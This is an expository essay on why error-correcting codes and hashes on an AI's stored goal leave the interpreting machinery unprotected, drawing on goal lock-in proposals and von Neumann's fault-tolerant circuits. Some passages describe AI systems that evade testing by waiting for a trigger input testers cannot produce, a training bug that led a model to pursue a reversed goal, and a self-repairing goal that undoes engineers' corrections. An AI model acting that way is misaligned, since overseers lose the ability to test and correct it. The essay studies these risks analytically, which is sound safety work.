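# Error-correcting a stored goal does not protect the machinery that interprets it

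## What checks on stored goals test, and what they leave out

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to data so that whoever reads it back can find and correct a limited number of changed symbols. Phones, hard drives and space probes depend on such codes. Some people argue that a machine could preserve its goals for billions of years by storing them in a good enough code and repairing the record often enough.

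A machine's stored goal is the set of bits that record what it is to pursue. These bits do nothing until something reads them, works out what they require in the current situation, and acts. Everything that turns them into behaviour (decoder, compiler, instruction set, runtime and hardware) is the machine's interpreter. A fault in the interpreter can change what the machine does while every check on the stored goal passes. The problem is worst for machines that run for a very long time with nobody around to fix them, and for replicators, which are machines or organisms that build working copies of themselves, including the machinery that reads their own instructions.

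### How a code repairs bits

The crudest code is repetition, which stores every bit three times and takes the majority when reading, so 101 counts as 1. This triples the length of the record, and the code fails if two bits in the same triple change.

Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, found a method that needs fewer resources. He worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which had built two relay computers for the Aberdeen Proving Grounds. Together they had 8,900 relays, and two or three failures occurred each day. Self-checking circuits detected the failures, but the computation often stopped afterward, and the machines ran unattended on nights and weekends. Hamming wanted a machine that could correct the error and continue.

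Hamming's code uses parity checks. A parity check is an extra bit, chosen so that the number of 1s in a group of positions is even. Changing one bit in the group makes the count odd, which reveals the error, but changing two makes it even again, so the check misses them. His seven-bit code carries four bits of information, in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and three check bits, in positions 1, 2 and 4. The first check covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third covers 4, 5, 6 and 7.

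The number 12 is 1100 in binary and 0111100 in Hamming's code. If a fault turns the fifth bit into a 0, the code becomes 0111000. The first group now holds 0, 1, 0, 0, which has an odd number of 1s, so the first check fails. The second group holds 1, 1, 0, 0 and passes. The third holds 1, 0, 0, 0 and fails. Writing 1 for each failure and 0 for each pass, from right to left, gives 101, which is binary for 5. The decoder then flips the fifth bit and recovers 12.

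This works because any two valid words differ in at least three positions, so a word with one wrong bit is still closer to the right word than to any other valid word. Only 16 of the 128 possible seven-bit strings are valid, and each of the other 112 is one bit away from exactly one valid word. The decoder therefore still finds a bit to "correct" when two bits have changed. For example, if the fifth and sixth bits of the word for 12 flip, the failed checks indicate position 3. The decoder flips the third bit and produces 0101010, the valid code word for 2. Engineers call a wrong result with no error signal silent corruption. Hamming added an eighth bit, a parity check over all the others, which detects double errors but cannot repair them.

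A checksum is a short value that a program computes from good data and recomputes later to see whether the data have changed. It can't repair errors, but it covers a whole file and can catch errors that the error-correcting code missed. For example, if a record of scores also stores their total and a 12 turns into a 2, the stored total will be ten higher than the sum of the scores. A plain sum misses changes that cancel out, and anyone who alters the data on purpose can compute a new sum to match. A cryptographic hash is a much stronger checksum, designed so that nobody can feasibly produce a different file with the same value.

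Codes and checksums test whether the stored bits have changed since they were written. Hamming described codes as "simply sets of symbols to which meanings or values are attached", and those meanings come from outside the code. He even counted two codes as equivalent if swapping 0 and 1 at some position in every codeword turns one code into the other.

### One flipped comparison

Write behaviour as

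b = I(g, x)

where g is the stored goal, x the situation, I the interpreter and b what the machine does. A check on the stored goal is some function h(g). Replace I with a faulty interpreter I′, and b may change. The value h(g) cannot, because I does not appear in it. That holds for a parity bit, for a 256-bit hash and for a bit-by-bit comparison with a perfect backup, so making the check on g stronger gains nothing here.

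Suppose the stored goal gives option A a score of 12 and option B a score of 5, and higher is better. In Hamming's code the record is 0111100 0100101. The program that chooses starts with A, then looks at B and switches if B's score is greater. Since 5 is not greater than 12, it stays with A. If one instruction is changed from "greater" to "less", the program switches to B, because 5 is less than 12. The record has not changed, so every parity check still passes and the checksum still matches. With ten options, the machine would pick the worst one and carry out that choice as skillfully as before.

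The physical change behind this can be tiny. On x86 processors, the kind in most desktop computers, the short forms of "jump if greater" and "jump if less or equal" have the hexadecimal codes 7F and 7E, which differ in one bit.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) arrived at the same structure while studying whether an observer can work out what people want by watching what they do. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. R assigns a number to each action in each state, and p turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state. The person's policy is therefore p(R). R corresponds to g, p to I, and the state to x.

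They then define a reversed planner, −p, by the rule −p(R) = p(−R). Given any reward function, −p does what p would do with the opposite one. If p picks the action with the highest immediate reward, −p picks the one with the lowest. Feed −p the reversed reward and the two minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

The doubly reversed pair behaves exactly like the original in every state, and no amount of watching will separate them. For a machine with a checksum on R, there are four cases:

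| Planner | Stored reward | Option picked | Checksum on the stored reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | R | A | passes |
| −p | R | B | passes |
| p | −R | B | fails |
| −p | −R | A | fails |

Reversing the planner does the same damage as reversing the reward, but the checksum detects only the reversed reward. In the bottom row, both are reversed, so the machine behaves properly even though the checksum fails. If an engineer responds by restoring the reward from a clean backup, the machine moves to the second row, where the checksum passes but the machine picks B.

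Armstrong and Mindermann also prove the more general result that, for any reward function and any policy, some planner maps the first to the second. Their proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always outputs that policy. Without assumptions about the planner, then, an intact R rules out no behaviour. The proof shows that such planners exist, not how likely they are, and a random fault in a planner seems far more likely to produce a crash or nonsense than competent pursuit of the opposite goal. But they also show that, in any reasonable programming language, (−p, −R) takes hardly more text to describe than (p, R), because negation is a short operation. Description length doesn't measure how often a failure occurs, but it does show that a small edit, of the kind programmers make, could completely reverse the working program.

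A bug at OpenAI once reversed the goal of a language model being trained on human ratings. The forum post *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* quotes the company's account of the experiment. A rewrite of the code flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for straying from ordinary language, so the model kept writing fluently while it aimed for whatever people rated lowest. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to produce only that. The researchers were asleep and noticed once training had finished. The ratings, which recorded what the model should pursue, were intact, and a checksum on them would have matched. The post cites the episode as a reason to find a reversed goal in a much more powerful AI less far-fetched.

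Checking b directly, instead of the record, tests the goal and interpreter together, but only in the situations somebody has tried. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive theoretical bounds on how well behavioural data alone can predict what an agent will do in new environments, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent.

### Where the fault can sit

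The comparison instruction is just one place for things to go wrong. Keep the same record, with 12 for A and 5 for B, and a fault in any layer of the interpreter can lead to B:

- The decoder turns code words into numbers. A decoder that takes the information bits from the wrong end turns 1100 into 0011, which is 3, and 0101 into 1010, which is 10.
- The compiler translates the program's text into machine instructions. If it puts "less" where the text has "greater", a programmer who inspects the text will find nothing wrong with it.
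- The instruction set fixes which operation each instruction number triggers. Move an unaltered program to a replacement processor with a different list, and the old number for "greater" may now trigger something else.
- The runtime is the software around the program: operating system, libraries, memory management. Suppose it hands over the options in the wrong order. The 12 then goes to B.
- The hardware carries out the operations. Say a defect in the comparison circuit makes the top bit of every number count as 0. Then 12 (1100) becomes 4 (0100), while 5 (0101) stays 5.

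The hardware fault does not affect scores below 8, because they do not use the top bit, so a machine that compares only those scores will work perfectly, perhaps for years. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which set out what became the standard vocabulary for faults, calls a fault dormant until some input makes it produce an error.

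### Hashing the interpreter

Much of the interpreter is software, so it can be protected in the same way as the goal. Let c be the interpreter's software and M the machine that runs it, so that b = M(c, g, x). A hash over both c and g will catch the altered jump instruction, which a hash over g alone would miss. It will not catch a mistake that was already in c when the hash was computed, such as the one the compiler introduced, and it does not cover M.

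A checker has to compute the new hash and compare it with the old one. If a fault inverts that comparison, the checker accepts altered files and rejects sound ones. A "pass" is the output of a second interpreter, so it is only as trustworthy as that interpreter. Hashing the checker's own code raises the same problem again, because another checker has to compute that hash. Avižienis and colleagues describe the same regress in the tools engineers use to build reliable systems, which have to be dependable too, "and so on".

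In practice engineers stop somewhere and choose the place with care. Arbaugh, Farber and Smith (1996), in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, did this for the start-up of an IBM PC, in a design they called AEGIS. They divided start-up into levels: a small core of start-up code, then the rest of the built-in start-up code, the expansion cards, the boot block (a short program that loads the operating system) and the operating system itself. Before a level hands over control, it hashes the code of the next level and checks the result against a stored digital signature. With s for "sound", L for a level's code and V for the check, the ideal chain is

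s₀ = true
sᵢ₊₁ = sᵢ and Vᵢ(Lᵢ₊₁)

Each level is sound if the level below it is sound and the check passes. Every level therefore depends on the core, which Arbaugh and colleagues explicitly assume is valid. They also assume that no adversary has replaced the processor or the motherboard. The core computes a checksum over itself to catch a failing memory chip, but the instructions for that check are stored in the core too.

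They made the part of the system that has to be trusted much smaller, though they did not remove the need for trust. Without the chain, an owner has to trust all of the start-up code and a 1,352-kilobyte operating system kernel. The chain reduces the trusted software to the core and its recovery code, and they estimated that it adds about a sixth of a second to each start on a 90 MHz Pentium.

Checks still leave a trusted base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for the checks to mean anything but that the checks do not test. The US standards agency NIST calls such components "inherently trusted" in *Roots of Trust* (2016). According to a definition from the international standards, given in the Estonian glossary AKIT under *root of trust*, such a component must always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected".

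Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, even if the acceptance is unthinking or unwilling, so a trusted component need not be reliable. They measure trust by how far a system lacks any means of tolerating failures in the part it depends on. If a machine hashes its stored goal and checks nothing else, its entire interpreter is trusted in this sense, whether or not its designers intended that.

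### Kinds of fault

Hamming's calculations concern random corruption, in which each bit has a small chance of changing, independently of the rest. For a word long enough to average one error, he put the chance of no error at about 37% and of two errors at about 18%. Engineers can use such calculations to choose a code strong enough for a given error rate, which is why the claim about preserving bits is credible.

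Systematic faults are mistakes in a design, so they recur wherever the design is used. Chipmakers publish lists of such mistakes in their processors, and Avižienis and colleagues note that new ones usually keep turning up for as long as a processor is in use. An error-correcting code offers no protection if a bug writes the wrong goal and then encodes it properly, because the result is a valid code word. Extra copies don't help either if they share the fault. Ten machines with the same defective comparison circuit would all pick the same wrong option, so a vote among them would be unanimous. A fault shared by several copies in this way is called a common-mode fault.

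Deliberate corruption differs from random faults because an attacker chooses the change. An attacker can replace one valid code word with another and compute a matching checksum. A hash prevents this only if the attacker cannot also overwrite the stored hash, so AEGIS relies on signatures that only the holder of a secret key can make. In the interpreter, an attacker can install the flipped comparison that a random fault would seldom produce, and leave it dormant until a chosen date or input.

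Faults also differ in whether they last. A transient fault changes a state once and leaves the part that produced the state sound. For example, a particle from space flips a bit in memory, and the error-correcting code flips it back. If the particle strikes the comparison circuit instead, the machine may pick B once and A every time after that. A permanent fault is a lasting change in a part or a rule, which then repeats the same error. The usual way to tell the two apart is to repeat the operation, but some permanent faults need such an intricate trigger that they look just like transient ones. Avižienis and colleagues group these permanent faults with transient faults as intermittent.

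Permanent faults also weaken the protection of the bits themselves. If the memory cell for the fifth bit sticks at 0, the decoder can repair the word for 12 on every reading, and the fault can go unnoticed. But the code can repair only one error per word, and the stuck cell already accounts for one. If a stray flip then hits the sixth bit, for example, the decoder returns 2 instead of 12.

A transient fault can become permanent if it strikes while a machine is compiling a new program or making a comparison circuit for its successor. The finished program or circuit then contains the error and malfunctions every time it is used. A single transient fault in a parent replicator can therefore cause a lasting defect in its child, even if the child's copy of the stored goal is perfect.

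## The proposal to preserve goals for billions of years with digital error correction

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that people could one day build institutions that pursue a fixed goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. Their argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think an institution with AGI could record detailed goals without losing any information and staff itself with AI systems that pursue them. It could also defend itself if most of the world's major powers had agreed to set it up. They claim that all this is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable.

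They are confident that a society could preserve the information and fend off disruption. They are less certain that the AI systems would keep acting on the preserved goals, and they admit that they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. Leaving aside alien civilizations, they still think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

### Storage and computation

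For storage, Finnveden and colleagues rely on the noisy-channel theorem from information theory. A channel can be a radio link, or a hard drive that someone writes now and reads later. Its capacity is the amount of information that gets through per bit sent, after losses to noise. If a code carries less information per bit than the capacity, using longer blocks of data can make the chance of error as small as desired. For example, if the capacity is one half, slightly more than two stored bits per bit of information are enough, however low the target error rate.

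Computation needs something extra, because errors can build up from one step to the next. They propose to break the computation into parts, run each part on several pieces of hardware, and pass the most common output on to the next part. The chance that the majority is wrong falls exponentially with the number of copies k, roughly as e^(−ck), where c depends on the hardware. To keep the total risk constant, a computation of w operations needs an error chance of about 1/w for each, which gives

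k ≈ (ln w)/c

Going from a million operations to a trillion only doubles the number of copies. The total work for w operations grows as w log w, in line with the cited results by John von Neumann and Nicholas Pippenger.

The proposal goes further than a checksum on the stored goal because it also protects the hardware, one layer of the interpreter, against random faults. But it explicitly assumes that the machine works with discrete numbers and that errors strike independently. Common-mode faults, such as a mistake in the program or processor design that every copy uses, violate the assumption of independence.

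### A petabyte for a billion years

A reader of the report asked how much extra storage a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) would need to keep the chance of any error over a billion years below 1%. Finnveden worked out an answer, and the report links to it.

He started from a published error rate for computer memory, 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ per byte per month. Dividing by 8 bits and 30 days gives about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ errors per bit per day. A billion years has 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, so the chance that a single unprotected bit never flips is

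e^(−1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ × 3.65 × 10¹¹) ≈ 0.4%

Next, he stored each bit several times and had the machine reset all the copies to their majority value once a day. With three copies, the majority goes wrong only if two flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the daily chance is 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or about 7 × 10⁻²². Over a billion years that comes to about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per bit, so about two million bits in a petabyte would still go wrong.

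With five copies, an error requires three to flip on the same day, and there are ten ways to choose the three. The daily chance falls to 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³, or about 3.4 × 10⁻³². Multiplying by the number of days and the number of bits gives a 0.01% chance of any error in the whole petabyte.

Finnveden then allowed for accidents that destroy a whole site, such as an earthquake. He assumed that each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any day, that somebody notices the loss at once, and that a replacement is ready within a day. With five sites, the chance that all of them fail on the same day is (0.001)⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵, which gives the data a 99.96% chance of surviving a billion years. Storing five copies of each bit at each of the five sites takes 25 petabytes for every petabyte of data.

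The arithmetic is right, and 25 is a small number. The same reader then asked whether spending 96% of its storage on redundancy would put a civilization at a disadvantage against its rivals. Finnveden replied that this depends on how much of its data the civilization has to protect. Protecting every bit this way would be a serious handicap, but protecting only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would take little extra storage.

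The estimate covers only the stored goal, not the machinery that interprets it, and it depends on the equipment that does the daily reset. Finnveden judged that voting errors would be negligible compared with bit flips in memory, provided the design keeps the voting errors from being too correlated. A billion years of daily resets on a petabyte requires about 3 × 10²⁷ votes. If one circuit took each vote and wrote the result into all five copies, a single wrong vote would produce five matching wrong bits, and later votes could not detect the error. To keep the total risk below 1%, that circuit could err no more than about three times in 10³⁰ votes. Giving each copy its own voting circuit helps, because a failed vote then corrupts only one copy, which the others can outvote the next day. In a footnote to the report, Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the operation that finds the most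 common output can fail, but they argue that a good procedure makes this unlikely to happen across much of the hardware at once.

Finnveden notes that somebody also has to supply electricity and replace worn-out drives, and adds that any essential part of the civilization that does this could run on error-corrected hardware too. Each of those parts would need its own calculation, which would hold only if the part's faults were random and independent.

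### Copies in many places

Voting among copies of a bit can't recover data if a meteor hits the computer and damages all its bits at once. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose keeping copies of data, AI systems and other resources in many places. An institution could then rebuild itself after any disaster that left at least one site intact.

Keeping copies at a fixed number of sites isn't enough to preserve a goal forever. If each of n copies has a daily chance p of failing, the chance of losing all of them on one day is pⁿ. That risk stays the same from day to day, so over unlimited time the loss becomes certain. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* contains a proof that a number of copies growing with the logarithm of time is enough for a non-zero chance of surviving forever. If p is one in a thousand, this means adding little more than one copy each time the system's age grows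 a thousandfold. Each copy in that paper is of a whole individual, so it would include the interpreter, but the result assumes that the copies' risks of dying are independent.

Finnveden and colleagues add that large-scale damage tends to be noticeable, because either somebody sees the accident or the system stops working at once. They contrast this with a hidden mutation that matters only rarely. Earthquakes and dropped computers fit their description, but the faulty comparison circuit in the previous section, which failed only for scores of 8 or more, is much more like the hidden mutation. If the fault is in the circuit's design, every site will have it, and rebuilding a site from the others will install it again.

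### Change through correct processing

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that error correction guarantees correct storage and execution but does not protect against "unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". An AI that pursues a goal in the real world has to learn facts and revise its rules of thumb. If its values are spread across many heuristics and intuitions, as human values seem to be, some of this learning might shift them. Error correction would then preserve the new values just as it had preserved the old ones.

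The meaning of a goal can also change while its wording stays the same, because most goals refer to other concepts. One of the proposal's examples of a goal that an institution might preserve is to make sure that future decisions are made democratically. Once people can copy minds, the AI has to decide whether a thousand copies of one person get a thousand votes. The stored sentence doesn't settle this, and either answer could change who governs.

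An AI might instead keep its goals cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking, for instance as an explicit function that scores outcomes. In that case, Finnveden told a reader, there is a straightforward argument that storing the file of values with enough redundancy would stabilize the goals. He assumed the system could learn and improve itself without any drift as long as nobody modified the file. But the machine in the previous section kept its scores separate this way too, and one flipped comparison still reversed its choice.

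Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions for AI systems that might drift. The institution could often reset its systems to a thoroughly tested state, and have systems that have learned little supervise those that have learned a lot. For important choices, it could take a majority vote among many copies. A very cautious institution could also halt philosophy, or even all technological progress, so that no unfamiliar question ever came up.

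A reader of the report described a case that would get past most of these precautions. A civilization has locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument that a new design would yield twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the civilization's AIs accept it because they share the flaw in reasoning it relies on. This is a common-mode fault in the interpreter, and a reset restores the flaw along with the values. Finnveden answered that a civilization could repeat its thinking under many different conditions and have many people and AIs review each argument. That would help to the extent that the reviewers reason differently, but copies of one tested mind differ very little.

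### A goal stored as a mind

Finnveden and colleagues' most interesting proposal addresses the problem of interpretation. A written goal depends on readers, who change over time, so they suggest storing the goal as one or more complete minds. These could be brain emulations (programs that reproduce a particular human brain's activity in detail) or AI systems that have spent a long time learning what the founders meant. When an unclear case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the mind, tells it the facts and asks for a judgment.

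The proposal moves much of the interpreter into the protected file. In the notation of the previous section, a hash now covers both the goal g and the software c that reasons about it. Starting the judge fresh for each case also removes one source of change, because the judge can't have drifted during earlier cases.

The facts of the new case could still cause some drift, and the proposal gives three signs of it. The new judgment may plainly contradict what the original mind said it wanted. A less-informed copy may hear a fair summary of the judgment and be confident that it breaks a rule that should never be broken. Or the judgment may depend on the order in which the mind heard the arguments. To guard against this last problem, the institution can start many copies, give each one the evidence in a different order, and let them compare conclusions.

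But a stored mind is still data, and running it takes hardware and an emulator, which computes the mind's next state from its present one. Suppose a new version of the emulator slightly weakens all the signals by which some neurons inhibit others. The emulated judge might become more impulsive and approve plans that the original would have refused, even though its file still matched its hash. Comparing copies would not reveal the change, because every fresh copy would share it, including the less-informed copies that supervise the judge. The file also doesn't contain the software that presents cases to the judge or the software that acts on its verdicts. If the latter treats "refuse" as "approve", a plan the judge refuses will go ahead, however well the judge is preserved.

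Restartable minds make known-answer tests unusually powerful. In such a test, an engineer runs an interpreter on recorded inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones on record. If the institution fixes all random inputs and the order of the arithmetic, a digital mind that starts from the same file and is given the same case should produce the same answer, down to the last bit. The founders could record thousands of cases, along with the mind's internal states at each step, and later engineers could replay them after every change of emulator or processor. The first such test would reveal the weakened signals.

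A replay can still miss a fault that none of the recorded cases triggers. Finnveden and colleagues, discussing AI systems in general, describe how a disloyal system could deliberately evade testing by waiting for an input that it can recognize but testers can't produce, such as the prime factors of a certain huge number. They propose supervising the system whenever such an input appears and inspecting its internal computations. Both remedies require more software and hardware that somebody has to trust.

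### Whether hashes put an end to mutation

Others have made stronger claims for error correction. In an online discussion about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, one participant argued that the analogy to biological mutation fails completely, because cryptographic hashes and backups could preserve the exact wording of the AI's values until the end of time using very few resources. On this view, the values could drift only through bad decisions, which a superintelligent AI would take care to avoid.

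The first part is nearly right, because a good hash will catch practically any random change, and a backup can then repair it. The conclusion about drift doesn't follow, because the hash doesn't protect the machinery that interprets the goal. A processor that compares two numbers wrongly hasn't made a bad decision in the sense the participant meant, though it may cause many. In biology, this is closer to a fault in the machinery that reads the stored text than to a mutation in the text. A defender could reply that a superintelligence would foresee this and protect its processors and compilers too. It probably would, but it would need methods other than hashing its values, and the reliability of hashes is no reason to think those methods would work equally well.

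Formation Research, a group that studies how undesirable goals could become permanent, fully accepts the storage argument and concludes that a digital entity could preserve its control over a domain "without error in perpetuity". It cites operating systems that behave consistently when their hardware changes. But they do so because manufacturers build new processors to run the old instructions and programmers test and repair the software when something breaks. A machine alone for a billion years would have to do this work itself.

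In the discussion under the forum post *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, one participant proposed that a first AI with the right goals could design a successor with enough error-correcting codes to be corrupted "approximately 0 times until heat death", the point when the universe runs out of usable energy. Remmelt Ellen, who was summarizing arguments by Forrest Landry, replied that this attributed "a magical quality" to error correction across levels of abstraction.

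Ellen went through the levels one by one. Engineers compare redundant copies when a bit flips on a drive, and use checksums when a message gets distorted on its way to another computer. Neither method helps when a harmful program arrives intact, so they need software that recognizes harmful programs. In a neural network, the harmful part may be a pattern of connections that causes no harm until a particular input activates it. Each new level needs its own definition of an error, and engineers learn little about correcting errors at one level from correcting them at the level before.

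This part of the objection is sound. A drive that returns a harmful program bit for bit has done its job.

Ellen also concludes, more broadly, that no combination of methods can keep a self-sufficient AI safe in the long run. One of Ellen's reasons is that monitoring the effects of a piece of code takes more code than the piece itself, so a system can never track all the side effects of its own parts. This argument overstates the problem for faults inside a computer. Digital circuits read any voltage in a certain range as a 1 and pass on a clean 1, so most microscopic disturbances disappear at the next step without anyone tracking them. A short program can also check a very large one for changes by hashing it. The argument is stronger for an AI's effects on the outside world, where there is no clean reference copy and an engineer may not be able to tell an error from a surprising success.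 Even there, the difficulty of tracking every effect doesn't prove that the harmful ones will escape control.

In another exchange, Shulman told Ellen that error-correcting codes keep the same programs available for eons to evaluate later changes, but don't cover every change that comes from learning. The two agree about what the codes do but disagree about whether a preserved program could reliably recognize harmful changes in everything built after it. Storage calculations can't settle that, and the preserved program would also need a machine that runs it correctly.

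### Goals that a system rebuilds

All these proposals treat the goal as a record to protect. In his July 2026 post *Goals That Grow Back*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggests another way for a goal to last. He distinguishes three grades of having a goal. A system has stored a goal if a sentence expressing it exists somewhere in the system. The goal is stable if the system's deliberate changes to itself don't lead away from it. The system possesses the goal if its ordinary activity would rebuild the goal after damage.

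Goertzel imagines deleting a goal from a language model's prompt. Nothing brings the goal back, and the model could pursue the opposite one just as easily. An honest person who somehow lost the explicit principle of honesty would probably arrive at it again, because honest people notice deception, find it an effort to evade a question, and remember what they have lost through lies. Goertzel also requires the rebuilt goal to control behaviour, so recovering the words alone doesn't count.

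He builds on the contraction-mapping framework in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024). A contraction mapping is a rule that shrinks distances by at least a fixed factor each time it is applied. If every deliberate change at least halves a system's distance from its intended goal, less than a thousandth of the original distance remains after ten changes. The new post extends this condition to changes the system doesn't choose, such as forgetting and corruption.

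Goertzel pictures a dial that reads zero when the goal is secure and rises as memories go missing or links to action break. Normal activity must turn the dial back down, and a small injury must raise it only a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each change or injury adds 3 to the reading, and that repair halves the reading before the next one arrives. From zero, the reading rises to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, but never reaches 6. Without repair, each change still adds only 3, but the reading goes to 3, 6, 9 and keeps climbing.

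Goertzel's most important repair rule for the problem of interpreters applies when the statement of a value is intact but no longer guides the system's decisions. The system then reconnects the two. A hash check would miss this fault because the statement hasn't changed. The repair rules and the query that reads the dial are also software, so they belong to the trusted base. Goertzel notes that an attacker could succeed without touching the goal, by starving the repair process of resources.

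To measure all this, he proposes that engineers copy a system into a sandbox, delete the goal's statement, erase supporting memories or cut its links to action, and then plot the recovery time against the amount of damage. They would hold back some kinds of damage to test whether the earlier results predict recovery from them. He says the mathematics is done but the experiments are still to come, so there is no evidence yet that his own systems have a goal in this sense.

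*Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a small experiment that is nearly the reverse of his test. The researchers restored an AI agent's original description of itself after a change, but the agent's original behaviour did not return. They had changed only text and memory, not the model's weights, so the result shows that restoring the record can fail to restore the behaviour even when the underlying network is the same. The experiment used one family of models and a few hand-built tasks, so it can't show how common the effect is.

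A goal that regenerates also has a weakness that a stored record lacks. A reader of Goertzel's post pointed out that the dial measures only movement away from the system's present goal and does not distinguish damage from justified correction. If the system has acquired a bad goal, it will repair that goal too, and undo its engineers' attempts to remove it. A protected copy of the original goal would at least give the engineers something to compare with the regenerated one. But the copy is a text, while the regenerated goal is spread across memories and habits, so comparing them also requires an interpreter.

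## Circuits that take a vote at every step

A machine that repairs its memory by majority vote needs a circuit to count the votes, and that circuit can fail too. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine when every part of it sometimes fails, including the parts that correct errors. He presented the work in five lectures at the California Institute of Technology and published it in 1956.

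Von Neumann's machines consist of gates, which take in a few bits and output one. Each time a gate operates, it outputs the wrong bit with the same probability e, regardless of what the other gates do or what happened before. These faults are transient, because a gate that has just failed is no more likely than any other to fail next time.

Without some correction, errors build up. Suppose a gate stores one bit by feeding its output back into its own input. After s cycles, the chance that the bit is still right is

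½ + ½(1 − 2e)ˢ

If e is 0.01, this comes to 57% after 100 cycles and keeps falling toward 50%, where the bit carries no information. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, gives a more general bound. If a gate corrupts 0s and 1s equally often, at most a fraction (1 − 2e)² of the information about an input survives the gate's noise. At e = 0.01 that is 96%, so a single chain of 100 gates passes on less than 2% of the information.

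### The error map of a voting gate

Von Neumann's remedy is a gate with three inputs that puts out whichever bit the majority of them carry. Suppose the three inputs should all be the same, and each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two inputs are wrong or all three are, which has probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

The voting gate itself fails with probability e. Its output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails:

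p′ = (1 − e)q + e(1 − q) = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

Three such outputs, from separate gates with separate inputs, can feed another voting gate, and p′ then takes the place of p. To find where the error rate settles after many rounds, set p′ = p. One solution is p = ½, since a vote among coin tosses is another coin toss. Dividing out that solution leaves

(1 − 2e)p² − (1 − 2e)p + e = 0

p = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e)))

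If e is greater than 1/6, the number under the root is negative and ½ is the only solution. Voting then fails however good the inputs are. With e = 0.2 and perfect inputs, the error rate rises from 0 to 0.2, 0.26, 0.30 and 0.33 in the first four steps, and continues toward ½. At exactly 1/6, the three solutions coincide and the error rate still approaches ½.

Below 1/6 there is a stable state with few errors. For e = 0.01 it lies at

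p = ½(1 − √(0.94/0.98)) ≈ 0.0103

Even if a fifth of the inputs are wrong at the start, the error rate falls to 0.112, 0.044, 0.016 and 0.011 in successive rounds, and settles at 0.0103. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the voting gate itself, which fails 1% of the time. Mistakes from earlier rounds add only about 0.0003, because they change the result of a vote only when at least two of its three inputs are wrong.

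The map also has a stable state at an error rate of 0.9897. If more than half the inputs are wrong at the start, repeated voting drives the error rate up to that level, because each vote restores the majority value whether it is right or wrong.

Later work showed that 1/6 is the limit for any design with three-input gates, at least among formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one place. Evans and Schulman (2003) found this in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, which gives the exact limit for formulas made of gates with any odd number of inputs. For formulas made of two-input gates, *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) proves that the limit is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%. For circuits of every kind, Sun derives a bound that rules out reliable computation with three-input gates once e passes about 21%,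 if the answer depends on many inputs.

### Why the answer has to stay spread out

A single output wire comes from a single last gate, so it is wrong at least as often as that gate fails. If the gate's failure rate e is 0.01, voting in earlier steps cannot bring the error rate of the final answer below 1%, which is too high for a machine that makes billions of decisions.

Von Neumann avoided the limit by never putting the answer on one wire. He replaced each wire with a bundle of N wires and each gate with N copies, with each copy taking one wire from each input bundle. A NAND gate outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1, and engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates. If two bundles should carry 1s, but 1% of the wires in each are wrong and the gates fail 0.5% of the time, about 2.5% of the output wires will be wrong, because a wrong input from either bundle makes a gate's output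 wrong. A few more such steps would ruin the signal.

A second layer therefore restores the bundle after each step. It splits every wire into three, shuffles the copies and feeds them in groups of three to N voting gates. According to the error map, this reduces the share of wrong wires from 2.5% to 0.7%, below the 1% in the original bundles. Each voting gate occasionally fails, and the answer is the value that most of their outputs carry, with no master voter to decide it.

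Without the shuffle, each voting gate would receive three copies of the same wire's signal. In circuits with feedback, an unshuffled bundle can also turn into N separate memory cells that each keep their own errors.

Circuits can tolerate more noise when preserving a signal than when computing with it. Pippenger (1986), in *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*, analyzed circuits made of minority gates, which output the opposite of the majority of their three inputs. In his scheme, some steps compute and others correct errors. Repeated correction can preserve a signal if gates fail less than 11.1% of the time, but the scheme can compute only if they fail less than about 9.5% of the time. Between these rates, a machine of this design could store a bit indefinitely but couldn't reliably compute with it. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023)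 calls the two limits the denoising threshold and the computation threshold.

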